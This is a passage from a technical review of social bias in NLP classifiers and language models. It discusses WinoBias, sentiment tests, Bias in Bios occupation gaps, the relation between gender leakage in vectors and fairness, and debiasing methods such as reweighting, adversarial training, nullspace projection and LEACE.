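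A simple calculation shows what the losses at 30 per cent imply. Suppose the mistakes make a model lose track of a fraction $q$ of the sentences, and that it then chooses the stereotypical person with probability $s$. On the original sentences, the models' average accuracy was 93.3 per cent when the stereotype agreed and 76.6 per cent when it conflicted. Their average losses were 4.8 and 9.8 points, so

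$$q(0.933 - s) = 0.048, \qquad q\bigl(0.766 - (1-s)\bigr) = 0.098,$$

which gives $q \approx 0.21$ and $s \approx 0.70$. On these assumptions, the models lost track of about a fifth of the sentences and then chose the stereotypical person 70 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have cost them more on the sentences that agree with the stereotype, where they had more accuracy to lose.

For example, in one sentence a carpenter stops a housekeeper and helps "him", meaning the housekeeper. Mistral was right in all ten attempts on the clean sentence, but chose the carpenter in eight of ten when the sentence contained mistakes. Its stated reason was that "housekeeper" usually refers to a woman. A model's stated reason isn't always its real one, but Mistral was right every time when "her" replaced "him" in the sentence with the same mistakes, which is consistent with that reason.

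Marcuzzi and colleagues also checked whether the mistakes lowered performance in general. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the same level of errors lowered the models' scores by 2.9 to 4.6 points, close to the drop on sentences that agree with the stereotype. Wrong prepositions did the most harm, probably because they obscure who did what to whom. On their own, they lowered scores on sentences that conflict with the stereotype by an average of 12.4 points, more than all four kinds of mistake combined.

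Part of the effect might instead come from memorisation. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* suggests that language models have probably seen WinoBias in training, because it is public. Mistakes in the text could then make a memorised sentence harder to recognise, and forgetting the answer would do more harm where the stereotype gives the wrong one. Training Llama to read text with mistakes reduced the growth in its bias from 5.2 points to 3.0. This supports poor comprehension as an explanation, especially because the training sentences included none of WinoBias's occupations.

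Among the Qwen models, the difference in accuracy on clean sentences shrank with size, from 20.0 points to 6.7. But the largest one lost the most accuracy, 11.3 points, when conflicting sentences contained mistakes. A test on well-written English could therefore make a model look safer than it is for people still learning the language. All five models are small or old by current standards.

### Feelings about jobs

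Sentiment classifiers, which judge whether a text is positive or negative, allow a different kind of test, using sentences that have no right answer. For *Good Secretaries, Bad Truck Drivers?*, Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi (2019) wrote 800 plain statements that a man or woman has one of 20 jobs, such as "This woman is a pilot". They gave the statements to three classifiers trained on film reviews and compared the probability of "positive" that each classifier assigned to sentences about men and sentences about women.

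A classifier based on word counts favoured women by 3.5 percentage points, and a recurrent neural network did so by 7.7. BERT favoured men by 4.0. In the film reviews, sentences about women were more positive than those about men, which may explain the first two results. Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi suggest that BERT's bias towards men came from its earlier training on general text.

BERT's results for individual jobs don't follow the pattern of the biographies. It favoured women most among pilots, who are mostly men, and favoured men most, by 13.2 points, among flight attendants, who are mostly women. If BERT simply preferred people in jobs associated with their gender, these results should have been reversed. It also had no general preference for men, since it favoured women by 3.9 points when the sentence said only that the man or woman was "a person".

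BERT also gave scientists an average probability of positive sentiment of 99 per cent and truck drivers 34 per cent, which resembles class prejudice. But such associations can come from incidental features of the training data. The two simpler classifiers rated secretaries highly because the training reviews praised *Secretary*, a 2002 film.

### Warmth and competence in court judgments

The stereotype content model has also inspired attempts to make classifiers fairer. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained LegalBERT, a language model for legal text, to predict which human rights people accused a state of violating. The data were 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. During training, a penalty pushed apart the vectors of 38 pairs of words with opposite meanings in warmth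 and competence.

The penalty didn't make the predictions more equal. Averaged over seven kinds of alleged violation, the gap in how often the model predicted a violation went from 14.9 to 15.6 points for gender and from 11.9 to 11.7 for ethnicity. Pairing the same words at random had much the same effect, so the link to warmth and competence made little difference.

This is weak evidence about stereotypes. Pushing *friendly* away from *unfriendly* doesn't remove a link between a group and either word. The researchers also identified groups crudely, by keywords. For gender, they compared 931 judgments that contained a gendered word with 69 that didn't, rather than comparing women with men. The result counts against this way of reducing bias, but it doesn't show that the model's errors were free of stereotypes.

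### Race, religion, dialect and disability

Results for gender don't necessarily carry over to other groups. Marcuzzi and colleagues also used BBQ, a set of questions that can't be answered from the accompanying text. The models had to choose between a stereotypical answer and its opposite. The score is the percentage of stereotypical choices minus the percentage of opposite ones.

| Attribute | Scores on clean text | Models whose score rose with 30% errors |
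|---|---|---|
| Gender | 6.0 to 23.5 | 5 of 5 |
| Race | 0.6 to 10.5 | 4 of 5 |
| Religion | 7.2 to 27.7 | 2 of 5 |

On clean text, all five models preferred stereotypes about religion more strongly than those about gender, with average scores of 20.5 and 12.4. Mistakes in the text didn't consistently strengthen the preference about religion, and few of the changes for race or religion were statistically significant. Poor comprehension may affect only gender stereotypes, or these questions may measure its effect less precisely than WinoBias does.

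Dialect raises a different problem because it is a trait of the writer, who may not mention any group. Research that Davani and colleagues review found that classifiers rate text in African American English as more offensive than other text. Marcuzzi and colleagues describe later work in which prejudice against the dialect affected language models' judgments of people's employability and criminality, even after training had reduced open bias. Davani and colleagues also cite evidence that language models associate phrases about disabled people with negative words, which can affect how a classifier judges a sentence about disability. These findings concern unequal treatment, but to test whether the errors follow stereotypes, researchers would also have to measure what people believe about the speakers or groups.

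### Measured and assumed stereotypes

These designs differ most in who or what decides that something is a stereotype.

| Test | Source of the stereotype | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Davani and colleagues, first study | Annotators' own ratings | Labels people give |
| Davani and colleagues, second and third studies | Word embeddings from Wikipedia | Labels in a corpus and classifiers' errors |
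| WinoBias, including the test with learners' mistakes | US labour statistics | Errors on fixed text |
| *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* | People's ratings of occupations | Preferences in ambiguous sentences |
| Vargas and colleagues | Sentence pairs written by crowdworkers | Differences between labels |
| Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi | US labour statistics and earlier research | Differences in sentiment |
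| El Kacemi and colleagues | Lists of opposite words | Differences between predictions |

Only the two tests that use people's ratings measure beliefs independently of the text or of who does a job. One tested annotators rather than a classifier, and the other used sentences in which the pronoun could refer to either person, so the models' choices were preferences rather than errors. Word embeddings trained on Wikipedia are at least separate from the Gab posts, but they mix what people believe about a group with the subjects writers tend to mention alongside it. According to *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026), automatic measures of warmth and competence still rely largely on word lists. The paper's dataset contains human judgments of whole sentences, which could show how a particular post portrays a group.

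Labour statistics are a reasonable guide to beliefs about carpenters (2 per cent women in WinoBias's figures) and secretaries (95 per cent), but a poor one for occupations with similar numbers of men and women. WinoBias treats editors as stereotypically female because 52 per cent are women, and salespeople as stereotypically male because 48 per cent are. Researchers could keep its sentences but replace these labels with survey ratings, choosing occupations for which the ratings and the statistics disagree about which gender is typical. Each sentence would still have a right answer, so the test would show whether a model's errors follow people's beliefs or the labour statistics.

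## Does more gender information in the vectors mean larger gaps?

In experiments, the amount of gender information in the vectors has predicted the size of the gaps poorly. Some difference is necessary, because a classifier can't recognise male surgeons more often than female ones unless their vectors differ in some way. But some researchers define bias as if more gender information meant larger gaps. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025), for example, counts a model as biased if gender is easier to extract from its vectors than from those of an untrained network of the same design.

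### What independence guarantees

The condition that De-Arteaga and colleagues tested on scrubbed text applies to vectors too. If women's and men's vectors have the same distribution within every occupation, any classifier built on those vectors has a TPR gap of zero, whatever its training data. A gap of zero doesn't imply that the distributions are the same, because a classifier may ignore the gender information in a vector.

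When the vectors do hold some gender information, a simple argument limits the size of the gap, because a gap can itself serve as a probe. Take equal numbers of female and male surgeons, and guess "man" for everyone the classifier labels a surgeon and "woman" for the rest. If the classifier recognises more of the men, these guesses are right with probability ½ + gap/2. De-Arteaga and colleagues' bag-of-words classifier found 71 per cent of the male surgeons and 54.5 per cent of the female ones, so its labels alone reveal a surgeon's gender with 58 per cent accuracy. If $A$ is the accuracy of the best possible probe on such a balanced group, then

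$$|\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{female}} - \mathrm{TPR}_{\text{male}}| \le 2A - 1 .$$

If the best possible probe predicts gender with 52.5 per cent accuracy, the gap can be at most 5 points. The limit rises to 36 points at 68 per cent accuracy and 80 points at 90 per cent, so guaranteeing a small gap requires removing nearly all the gender information. A low score from a weaker probe does not guarantee a small gap.

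All of this concerns people in the same occupation. Some methods instead try to make the vectors independent of gender across everyone, which can still leave a gap. Suppose 80 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women are surgeons, and the rest are nurses. If the vectors are independent of gender overall, the classifier must label the same share of each group "surgeon", say half. It can correctly label at most 50 of the 80 male surgeons, a TPR of 62.5 per cent, but it can correctly label all 20 female surgeons, a TPR of 100 per cent. The gap could be 37.5 points even though no probe could detect anyone's gender from the vectors.

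Accuracy also suffers, because at least 30 of the women the classifier labels as surgeons must be nurses, and it must miss at least 30 male surgeons. It therefore classifies at most 70 per cent of people correctly. It could equalise the TPRs only by missing female surgeons it could have found.

### Four ways of training the same classifier

Orgad and colleagues trained RoBERTa to predict occupations from four versions of the biographies: original, scrubbed, subsampled and oversampled. Subsampling discards biographies until every occupation has as many women as men, while oversampling repeats biographies of the minority gender instead. They trained ten models on each version and tested them on equal numbers of women and men in every occupation.

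They measured gender information by compression, which is how much a probe can shorten a coded list of people's genders. Then they froze the network except for its final layer, which turns vectors into occupation labels. They replaced that layer and trained the new one on the original data. The average gaps in the table are absolute values, calculated by dividing their published totals by 28.

| Training data | Compression | Gap-share correlation | Average gap | Correlation after retraining | Average gap after retraining |
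|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 8.5 points | 0.78 | 8.9 points |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 7.7 points | 0.81 | 9.3 points |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 5.7 points | 0.70 | 7.7 points |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 7.2 points | 0.71 | 7.1 points |

Before retraining, compression is a poor predictor of the gaps. Scrubbing removed the most gender information but hardly lowered the gap-share correlation. Subsampling more than halved the correlation without reducing accuracy, but compression changed no more than it normally does between runs. Oversampling doubled compression, yet the gaps became slightly smaller.

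These results are also a problem for the definition of bias in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*. An untrained RoBERTa has a compression of 5.61, so by that definition the classifier trained on the original data is not biased, even though it has the largest gaps of the four.

Orgad and colleagues suggest that subsampling works because it stops the model from learning to connect gender with occupation. Scrubbing leaves that connection in place for any gender cues that remain. A probe could still identify gender from the scrubbed model's vectors with 68.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 90.7 per cent on the original data. This supports the explanation based on occupation odds. Steed and colleagues found that balancing the data hardly changed a pretrained model's gaps. In Orgad and colleagues' study, oversampling hardly changed the gaps either, but subsampling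 did, so the result may depend on how researchers balance the data.

Another experiment more clearly separates the gender information in the vectors from the classifier's use of it. Orgad and colleagues left the pretrained RoBERTa unchanged, with a compression of 10.12, and trained only the final layer. Training on the original data gave a gap-share correlation of 0.84 and an average gap of 11.0 points. Training on subsampled data gave 0.16 and 5.8 points, and accuracy rose slightly, from 82.4 to 83.1 per cent. Each biography's vectors were identical in both cases, so gender information in the vectors cannot explain the difference.

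### Superficial debiasing

After retraining, the subsampled model's gap-share correlation went back up from 0.32 to 0.70. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing, because the gaps had shrunk but the vectors still held information that a new final layer could use to bring them back. The scrubbed model, which had the least gender information, barely changed. The four average gaps after retraining are in the same order as the four compression scores, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

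The smaller gap is real for a surgeon when a recruiter searches with the subsampled model. The label "superficial" matters more to a company that reuses the network and trains a new final layer for another task, perhaps on unbalanced data.

Orgad and colleagues then compared compression with a range of gap measures across all the training runs. Besides TPR and precision, they used the false positive rate, the share of people outside an occupation whom the classifier assigns to it. For each rate they calculated both the total size of the gaps and their correlation with the share of women. Three broader measures compare probability distributions:

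- Independence compares the predictions for each gender with those for everyone.
- Separation does the same among people with the same actual occupation.
- Sufficiency compares the actual occupations of people who received the same prediction.

They repeated the study with a program that identifies whom a pronoun refers to, and tested it on WinoBias. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in each measure that a linear fit on compression explains.

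| Gap measure | Occupations, before retraining | Occupations, after | Pronouns, before | Pronouns, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR gap, correlation with share of women | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| TPR gap, total | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| False positive gap, correlation | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| False positive gap, total | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Precision gap, correlation | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
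| Precision gap, total | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Independence | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Separation | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Sufficiency | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| F1 difference between WinoBias halves | – | – | 0.82 | 0.71 |

For occupations, the $R^2$ of 0.05 before retraining the final layer corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 in magnitude, and the 0.45 after retraining to about 0.7. Compression is therefore a fair guide to the gaps after retraining but a poor one before. False positives are an exception, since their total was more closely related to compression before retraining than after. With DeBERTa, a newer model, compression was less closely related to total TPR gaps, with an $R^2$ of 0.00 before retraining and 0.20 after.

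The high figures for pronouns are less impressive than they look. The researchers trained that program on the original text, on text with names hidden, on text with a gender-swapped copy added, and on text with both changes. Swapping lowered compression from about 2.0 to 1.5 and the F1 difference from about 7 points to 2, while hiding names barely changed either. The results therefore fall into two clusters, and a straight line through two clusters always fits well. The probe also predicted something different, the gender stereotypically associated with a profession, using the profession's vector with the pronoun masked. That stereotype is much closer to what WinoBias tests than a biography subject's gender is to what a TPR gap measures.

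The result also depends on the source of the figures for the share of women in each occupation. When Orgad and colleagues recalculated the occupation results with US labour figures instead of shares in the training data, compression was no longer related to the correlation between TPR gaps and the share of women.

### Less leakage without smaller gaps

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, compared eight training methods on two tasks. The first was to predict whether a tweet was happy or sad, and the protected attribute was whether its author wrote in African American or Standard American English. In the training data, 80 per cent of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80 per cent of the sad ones were in Standard American English, but the test data were balanced. The second task was to predict occupations from the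 Bias in Bios corpus. The researchers measured leakage by how accurately a small neural network could predict the protected attribute.

Some methods are designed to remove the attribute from the vectors, while others are designed to equalize performance directly, regardless of what the vectors contain. The last two rows show the researchers' own method, contrastive training, which rewards the model for mixing the groups' vectors. The gaps are RMS TPR gaps in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

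| Method | Gap, tweets | Leakage, tweets | Gap, biographies | Leakage, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.8 | 87.9% | 14.9 | 98.0% |
| Repeated linear projection | 14.4 | 86.7% | 11.4 | 97.6% |
| Adversarial training | 9.6 | 78.8% | 9.4 | 88.6% |
| Attribute supplied to the model, with balanced training | 9.9 | 100.0% | 9.6 | 100.0% |
| Resampling for equal performance | 9.4 | 88.4% | 10.5 | 98.0% |
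| Reweighting for equal performance | 9.9 | 85.7% | 11.6 | 97.2% |
| Mixing the groups overall | 11.9 | 54.2% | 15.7 | 76.3% |
| Mixing the groups within each label | 15.9 | 80.1% | 14.8 | 84.9% |

Two rows show that more leakage does not always mean larger gaps. Giving the model the attribute made leakage complete, but the gap for biographies fell by a third. Mixing the groups overall gave the lowest leakage on both tasks, but the gap for biographies was slightly larger than with ordinary training.

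Mixing women and men within each occupation is meant to produce the independence that guarantees a zero gap. Its failure on the biographies is consistent with the theory, because it was far from achieving that independence. If a probe can identify gender within an occupation with 84.9 per cent accuracy, the gap can be as large as 70 points under the theory. Shen and colleagues think their method struggles with as many as 28 classes, and it did compare better with the other methods in tests on fewer occupations.

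The correlation between low leakage and small gaps was 0.072 for tweets and −0.222 for biographies. Shen and colleagues sorted the methods into five groups, fitted a normal distribution to the results and drew 20,000 artificial points from each group to weight the groups equally. The artificial points add no information, and with only eight methods, a correlation of 0.072 is compatible with true values from about −0.7 to 0.7. The individual comparisons are therefore better evidence than the correlations.

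### Word associations and the people who use a model

Cabello and colleagues study a different pair of quantities, association bias and empirical fairness to a model's users. They start with a thought experiment in which people from the north, east, west and south write texts that a classifier sorts into positive, negative and neutral. Northerners use "eastern" as a complaint, easterners use "western", westerners use "southern" and southerners use "northern". These words make up a quarter of what each group writes, and the rest consists of three words that everyone uses in the same way, one positive, one negative and one neutral.

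A classifier trained on these texts learns to treat all four regional words as negative. This is association bias, but the classifier also relies on it to classify everyone's texts correctly. Suppose a developer makes "northern" neutral to be fair to northerners. Northerners' results don't change, because they never use the word, but the classifier loses a cue it needs for a quarter of southerners' texts. Removing an association with one group can therefore worsen results for another group without improving them for the first.

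The argument depends on who uses which words. Correcting the associations of a group's name would help that group's own users if they used the name more than other people, or used it differently. Cabello and colleagues call this condition the in-group affinity assumption and give evidence against it. On Chinese social media, the names of male pop stars are among the best clues that a user is a young woman, and on Twitter, Democrats mention the Republican party more than Republicans do. Reclaimed slurs are an exception, because members of the group use them differently from other people.

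They then tested 13 language models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. Three measures of association bias compared how closely each model linked *he* and *she* with 60 occupations. To measure fairness, they gave the models sentences with a missing word that men and women had already filled in, and calculated how much more often each model's first guess matched the men's answers than the women's. A second fairness measure also gave credit when a person's answer appeared lower on the model's list of guesses. RoBERTa's smaller version was among the most biased by one association measure but had the smallest gap by the second fairness measure.

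The thought experiment proves that association bias and empirical fairness can be independent, but the experiment is weak evidence that they usually are. The largest gap in agreement between men and women was 1.63 percentage points, so there was very little unfairness for association bias to predict. Cabello and colleagues published only the signs of the correlations, but their published scores are enough to calculate the sizes, ignoring whether each score favours men or women. Five of the six correlations lie between −0.15 and 0.19, and the sixth is 0.61. With 13 models and six comparisons, the 0.61 could easily be chance, and so could the five near zero if the true correlations were moderate.

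### Why the studies disagree

Orgad and colleagues recommend compression as an indicator of gender bias, while Shen and colleagues conclude that leakage and fairness are unrelated. But their results for biographies are similar before retraining. Shen and colleagues' correlation of −0.222 gives an $R^2$ of 0.05, the same as Orgad and colleagues found for total TPR gaps at that stage. Orgad and colleagues reached their more favourable conclusion after retraining the final layer, which Shen and colleagues did not do.

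The tweets and biographies also differ in whose attribute the vectors reveal. In the tweets it is the writer's dialect, which affects the wording throughout, whereas in Bias in Bios it is the gender of the person described. Cabello and colleagues cite the study by Shen and colleagues as evidence about writers' attributes, which fits the tweets but not the biographies. Cabello and colleagues' own fairness measure compares a model with the word choices of men and women, so it doesn't predict what happens to women described in biographies.

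Leakage can also be so high everywhere that it has no room to vary. In Shen and colleagues' biographies, five of the eight methods had leakage of 97 per cent or more. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, explain how much this depends on the texts. If a fraction $\alpha$ of them contain a clear gender marker and the rest contain no clue, their formula for the highest possible AUROC reduces to

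$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)^2 ,$$

because a probe has to guess only when neither of the two texts it compares has a marker. With markers in every text the score is 1, and with markers in 30 per cent of texts it is 0.755, for the same model. Researchers usually test vectors on sentences that all mention gender, while the texts in an application often don't. Hai and Li suggest this as one reason why tests of internal bias predict behaviour so poorly.

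Most earlier research compared performance with measures of association, not leakage. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable correlation for word embeddings. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to 19 language models. The internal and external measures did not necessarily correlate, even after the researchers corrected for noise in the test data and mismatched definitions of bias.

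The internal measures give conflicting results, which makes this question harder to answer. *How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023) applied three published treatments for gender bias to BERT and ALBERT. One treatment greatly improved BERT's score on a test of distances between vectors but worsened its score on a test of word probabilities, and another did the reverse. A probe could still detect gender associations after treatment. No treatment by itself significantly reduced the TPR gaps on the biographies.

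Noise is another obstacle. In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) reworded stereotype test items without changing their meaning and found a correlation of only 0.48 between an item's old and new scores. With a reliability of 0.48, item scores can't be expected to correlate above about 0.69 (the square root of 0.48) with any other measure. Averages over many items are less noisy, so noise affects comparisons between single items more than comparisons between models.

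### Tests on newer language models

According to *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), some studies found weak links between internal and external bias in models trained further for a task, while others found stronger links in models that were only given instructions. *Bias after Prompting*, for example, reports correlations of at least 0.94 between gender bias before and after prompting, across 40 occupations in WinoBias.

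"Intrinsic" bias in this comparison means the probabilities a model gives to possible answers, so the result is not evidence about vectors. The comparison also uses the same sentences and the same measure on both sides, which removes a source of noise but makes agreement much more likely. Correlations for other attributes were as low as 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the amount of bias stayed the same. In Llama 3 70B, the average difference between male and female pronouns fell from 22.0 to 9.9 points when the model received instructions.

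An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, tested this more directly on the Bias in Bios corpus with four language models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. They took 135 biographies of women and 135 of men from each occupation, with names and pronouns removed, and inserted each of 470 first names into all of them, which made more than 3.5 million prompts per model. Because every name appeared in the same biographies, any difference between names had to come from the name itself.

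To locate gender inside a model, they compared the vectors of nine pairs of words, such as *she* and *he*, and found the direction in which the pairs differed most. A name's position along this direction measures how feminine the model's vector for it is. They then calculated two correlations for each occupation. The bias coefficient is the correlation between the share of women among people with a name and the model's TPR for biographies with that name. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.68 for dietitians and −0.55 for pastors, so biographies with more feminine names tended to have a higher TPR for dietitians and a lower one for pastors. The internal coefficient is the correlation between a name's position along the gender direction and the probability the model gave the correct occupation.

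Across the 28 occupations, the rank correlation between the two coefficients was 0.61 for Llama and 0.76 for Mistral 7B. The internal coefficient missed some biases, such as those for nurses and journalists, and suggested biases for physicians and accountants that didn't appear in the predictions. The moderate agreement is partly due to the method, because the internal coefficient uses the model's output probabilities, which also determine the TPR.

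The internal coefficient also measures how strongly a prediction changes with gender, not how much gender information there is. The same 470 names were used for every occupation, but their effect ranged from clearly positive to clearly negative, which the amount of information alone could hardly explain.

Information that a model does not use now can still affect its decisions later. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports that language models made equal mortgage decisions for applicants of two races, even though the models' internal vectors differed by race. When the researchers altered the vectors directly, the decisions changed, so the models could use the difference. Another language model could also find prompts that significantly disadvantaged applicants with Black-associated names, even when it was not explicitly asked for biased outcomes. A lender who tested only one prompt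 would not know how the decisions might change under another.

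## Does removing gender information close the gaps?

Removing gender information usually narrows the gaps, sometimes by half, but no removal method in the main studies of the biographies closes them. The methods that remove the most gender information also lose much of the information about occupation. Adjusting the classifier's decisions separately for women and men can close the gaps without removing anything, but this requires knowing each person's gender.

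### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting leaves the biographies alone and changes how much each one counts in training. If an occupation has $n_y$ biographies, $n_{g,y}$ of them about people of gender $g$, each of those gets the weight

$$\frac{n_y}{2\,n_{g,y}} .$$

With 17,236 female and 1,735 male nurses, counting each woman 0.55 times and each man 5.47 times gives the two groups the same total weight. Weighting every occupation this way removes the difference in occupation odds between women and men. But each male nurse then counts about ten times as much as each female nurse, so a few unusual men can noticeably affect the classifier.

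Cheng and colleagues' classifiers still had RMS gaps of 6 to 11 points after this treatment. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, a related method narrowed the gap by about three points but barely changed leakage, so reweighting doesn't work by removing gender from the vectors.

### A penalty based on names

Reweighting requires a gender label for every training biography. Employers often don't have these labels, and the law may restrict their use, so Romanov and colleagues used people's names instead. Word embeddings of names carry information about gender, race and age, because how common a name is varies with all three.

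For each person $i$, they averaged the embeddings of the first and last name to get a vector $n_i$. During training, they took the probability $p_i$ that the classifier gave to the person's true occupation and calculated how it varied with the name vector among the people in each occupation $c$:

$$l_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i\,:\,y_i=c} (p_i - \bar p_c)(n_i - \bar n_c),$$

where $N_c$ is the number of people in the occupation and the bars denote averages over them. If the classifier is more confident about surgeons called John than about surgeons called Mary, $l_c$ is not zero. The average length of the vectors $l_c$, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, is added to the quantity that training minimises. A second version sorts the name vectors into clusters and penalises differences between the clusters' average probabilities. Neither version uses names once training is over.

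On the full biographies, the RMS gender gap fell from 17.3 points to 16.5 at best, while the average true positive rate fell from 78.8 to 78.1 per cent. On scrubbed biographies, the gender gap fell from 11.1 points to 10.7. The race gap on the full biographies fell from 5.1 points to 4.7, but the researchers had inferred race from the same names that the penalty uses.

The penalty rightly compares people within an occupation, but the classifier overfit. It had a weight for each of more than 11,000 words, enough to satisfy the penalty on the training biographies without treating new ones more equally. In one case the gap was 5 points on the training data and 11.2 on the test data. The method did much better on American census records, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. There the gender gap fell from 29.9 to 16.3 points, and accuracy fell by only half a point. But those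 records have few features, one of which is sex, and they lacked names, so the researchers assigned them from lists sorted by gender and race.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training often puts a gradient reversal layer between the network and the adversary, a classifier that tries to predict gender from the network's vectors. The layer passes each vector to the adversary unchanged, but flips the sign of the corrections that training sends back to the network. The adversary learns to predict gender better, while the reversed corrections push the network towards vectors that make gender harder to predict.

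In Shen and colleagues' comparison, adversarial training cut the RMS gap on the biographies from 14.9 to 9.4 points but left most of the leakage. Elazar and Goldberg had also found that leakage persisted after adversarial training on tweets.

Adversarial training might still be a convenient substitute for scrubbing, which depends on a list of words that someone has to choose. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) compares the two on 24,000 synthetic applicant profiles, each with a short biography. Each profile has an unbiased suitability score and one deliberately biased by gender. The models learned from the biased scores, as a company with a history of discrimination would have to. The researchers then counted how many of the 100 applicants with the highest unbiased scores appeared in each model's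 top 100.

They did this with nine ways of turning the biographies into vectors, from 300-entry word embeddings to OpenAI's commercial models. The table shows averages over all nine.

| Biographies | Training | Share of the best applicants found | Men's share minus women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Ordinary | 67% | 54 points |
| Full | Adversarial | 76% | 31 points |
| Scrubbed | Ordinary | 74% | 16 points |
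| Scrubbed | Adversarial | 78% | 19 points |

Scrubbing alone narrowed the gap more than adversarial training alone, even though the researchers' selection rule gave models trained on full biographies more room to trade accuracy for fairness. Combining adversarial training with scrubbing identified a few more of the best applicants but did not reliably narrow the gap. The published shares imply that the best 100 applicants included about 49 men and 51 women, so one person changes either group's share by about two percentage points.

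Scrubbing didn't hide gender either. Classifiers predicted it with 97 to 99.5 per cent accuracy from the full profiles and 74.5 to 80.2 per cent from the scrubbed ones. The highest accuracy on scrubbed text came from text-embedding-3-large, the larger of the two OpenAI models, so better text representations may also capture faint cues better. Real CVs are messier than these profiles and probably contain more such cues.

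### Projecting gender out of the vectors

Other methods leave the network unchanged and edit the vectors it produces. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, which Elazar and colleagues later used to test what BERT relies on. In each round, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict gender and removed the direction it used from every vector. After the last round, they retrained the occupation classifier on the edited vectors.

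Each gender classifier was trained on people from a single randomly chosen occupation. Otherwise, the procedure might make gender undetectable across the whole corpus but leave it detectable within a single occupation, such as nursing.

A small example shows why one round is not enough. Suppose the vectors have two entries and there are as many women as men. The women's vectors average (0.5, 0.5) and the men's (−0.5, −0.5). Across everyone, the first entry has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The second entry is the more reliable clue because it varies less, so the best linear gender classifier (by squared error) gives it four times the weight. Its direction, scaled to length 1, is

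$$w = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{17}}(1, 4) \approx (0.24,\ 0.97).$$

For a biography with the vector $h = (2, 1)$, the component along $w$ is $6/\sqrt{17} \approx 1.46$, and removing it gives

$$h' = (2, 1) - 1.46 \times (0.24,\ 0.97) \approx (1.65,\ -0.41).$$

This classifier now gives every biography the same score. But the edit moves the women's average to (0.35, −0.09) and the men's to (−0.35, 0.09), so a new classifier can still use the difference between them. A second round would remove that difference too, but because each biography's vector has only two entries, it would also remove all the other information.

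BERT's vectors have 768 entries, so they can withstand many more rounds of removal. The table gives results on the full biographies, with names and pronouns left in.

| Representation | Rounds | Accuracy | RMS TPR gap | Gap-share correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 100 | 78.2% → 80.1% | 20.3 → 12.4 points | 0.894 → 0.670 |
| Word embeddings | 150 | 78.1% → 73.0% | 18.4 → 8.9 points | 0.896 → 0.425 |
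| BERT | 300 | 80.9% → 75.2% | 18.4 → 9.5 points | 0.883 → 0.470 |

This is a larger improvement than scrubbing gave. For word embeddings, De-Arteaga and colleagues' gap-share correlation was still 0.71 after scrubbing. Discarding directions lowered accuracy by five or six points for the two denser representations but raised it for the bag of words, perhaps by reducing overfitting. For BERT, 300 rounds remove up to 300 of the 768 dimensions, and it is unlikely that all of them had much to do with gender.

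In the bag-of-words classifier, the words whose weights changed most were *ms.*, *mr.*, *his* and *her*, as one would hope. Removing directions learned from data worked better than removing directions chosen by hand. In a separate test on word embeddings by Ravfogel and colleagues, a linear classifier could sort words by gender with 54.4 per cent accuracy after they removed ten learned directions, compared with 80.7 per cent after they removed ten directions taken from pairs such as *woman* and *man*.

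### Erasing gender in one step

In the two-entry example, mean projection solves the problem in one step. It removes the direction from the men's average to the women's, (1, 1), which makes both averages (0, 0). *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested the method on word embeddings. One projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method and changed the rest of the vectors less.

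*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection is enough. It proves that no linear classifier can predict the group better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average vector. Under the usual convex loss functions, replacing each person's prediction with the average prediction for their group never increases the average loss. A linear classifier's average prediction for a group is the same as its prediction for the group's average vector. So if women and men have the same average vector, they have the same average prediction, and the classifier can't beat a constant guess.

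Equal averages are also equivalent to zero covariance between gender and every entry of the vector. If $Z$ is 1 for women and 0 for men,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, Z) = P(Z=1)\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[X_i \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\bigr),$$

which is zero only if the women's average for entry $i$ equals the overall average. Many projections achieve this. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the mean squared distance they move:

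$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

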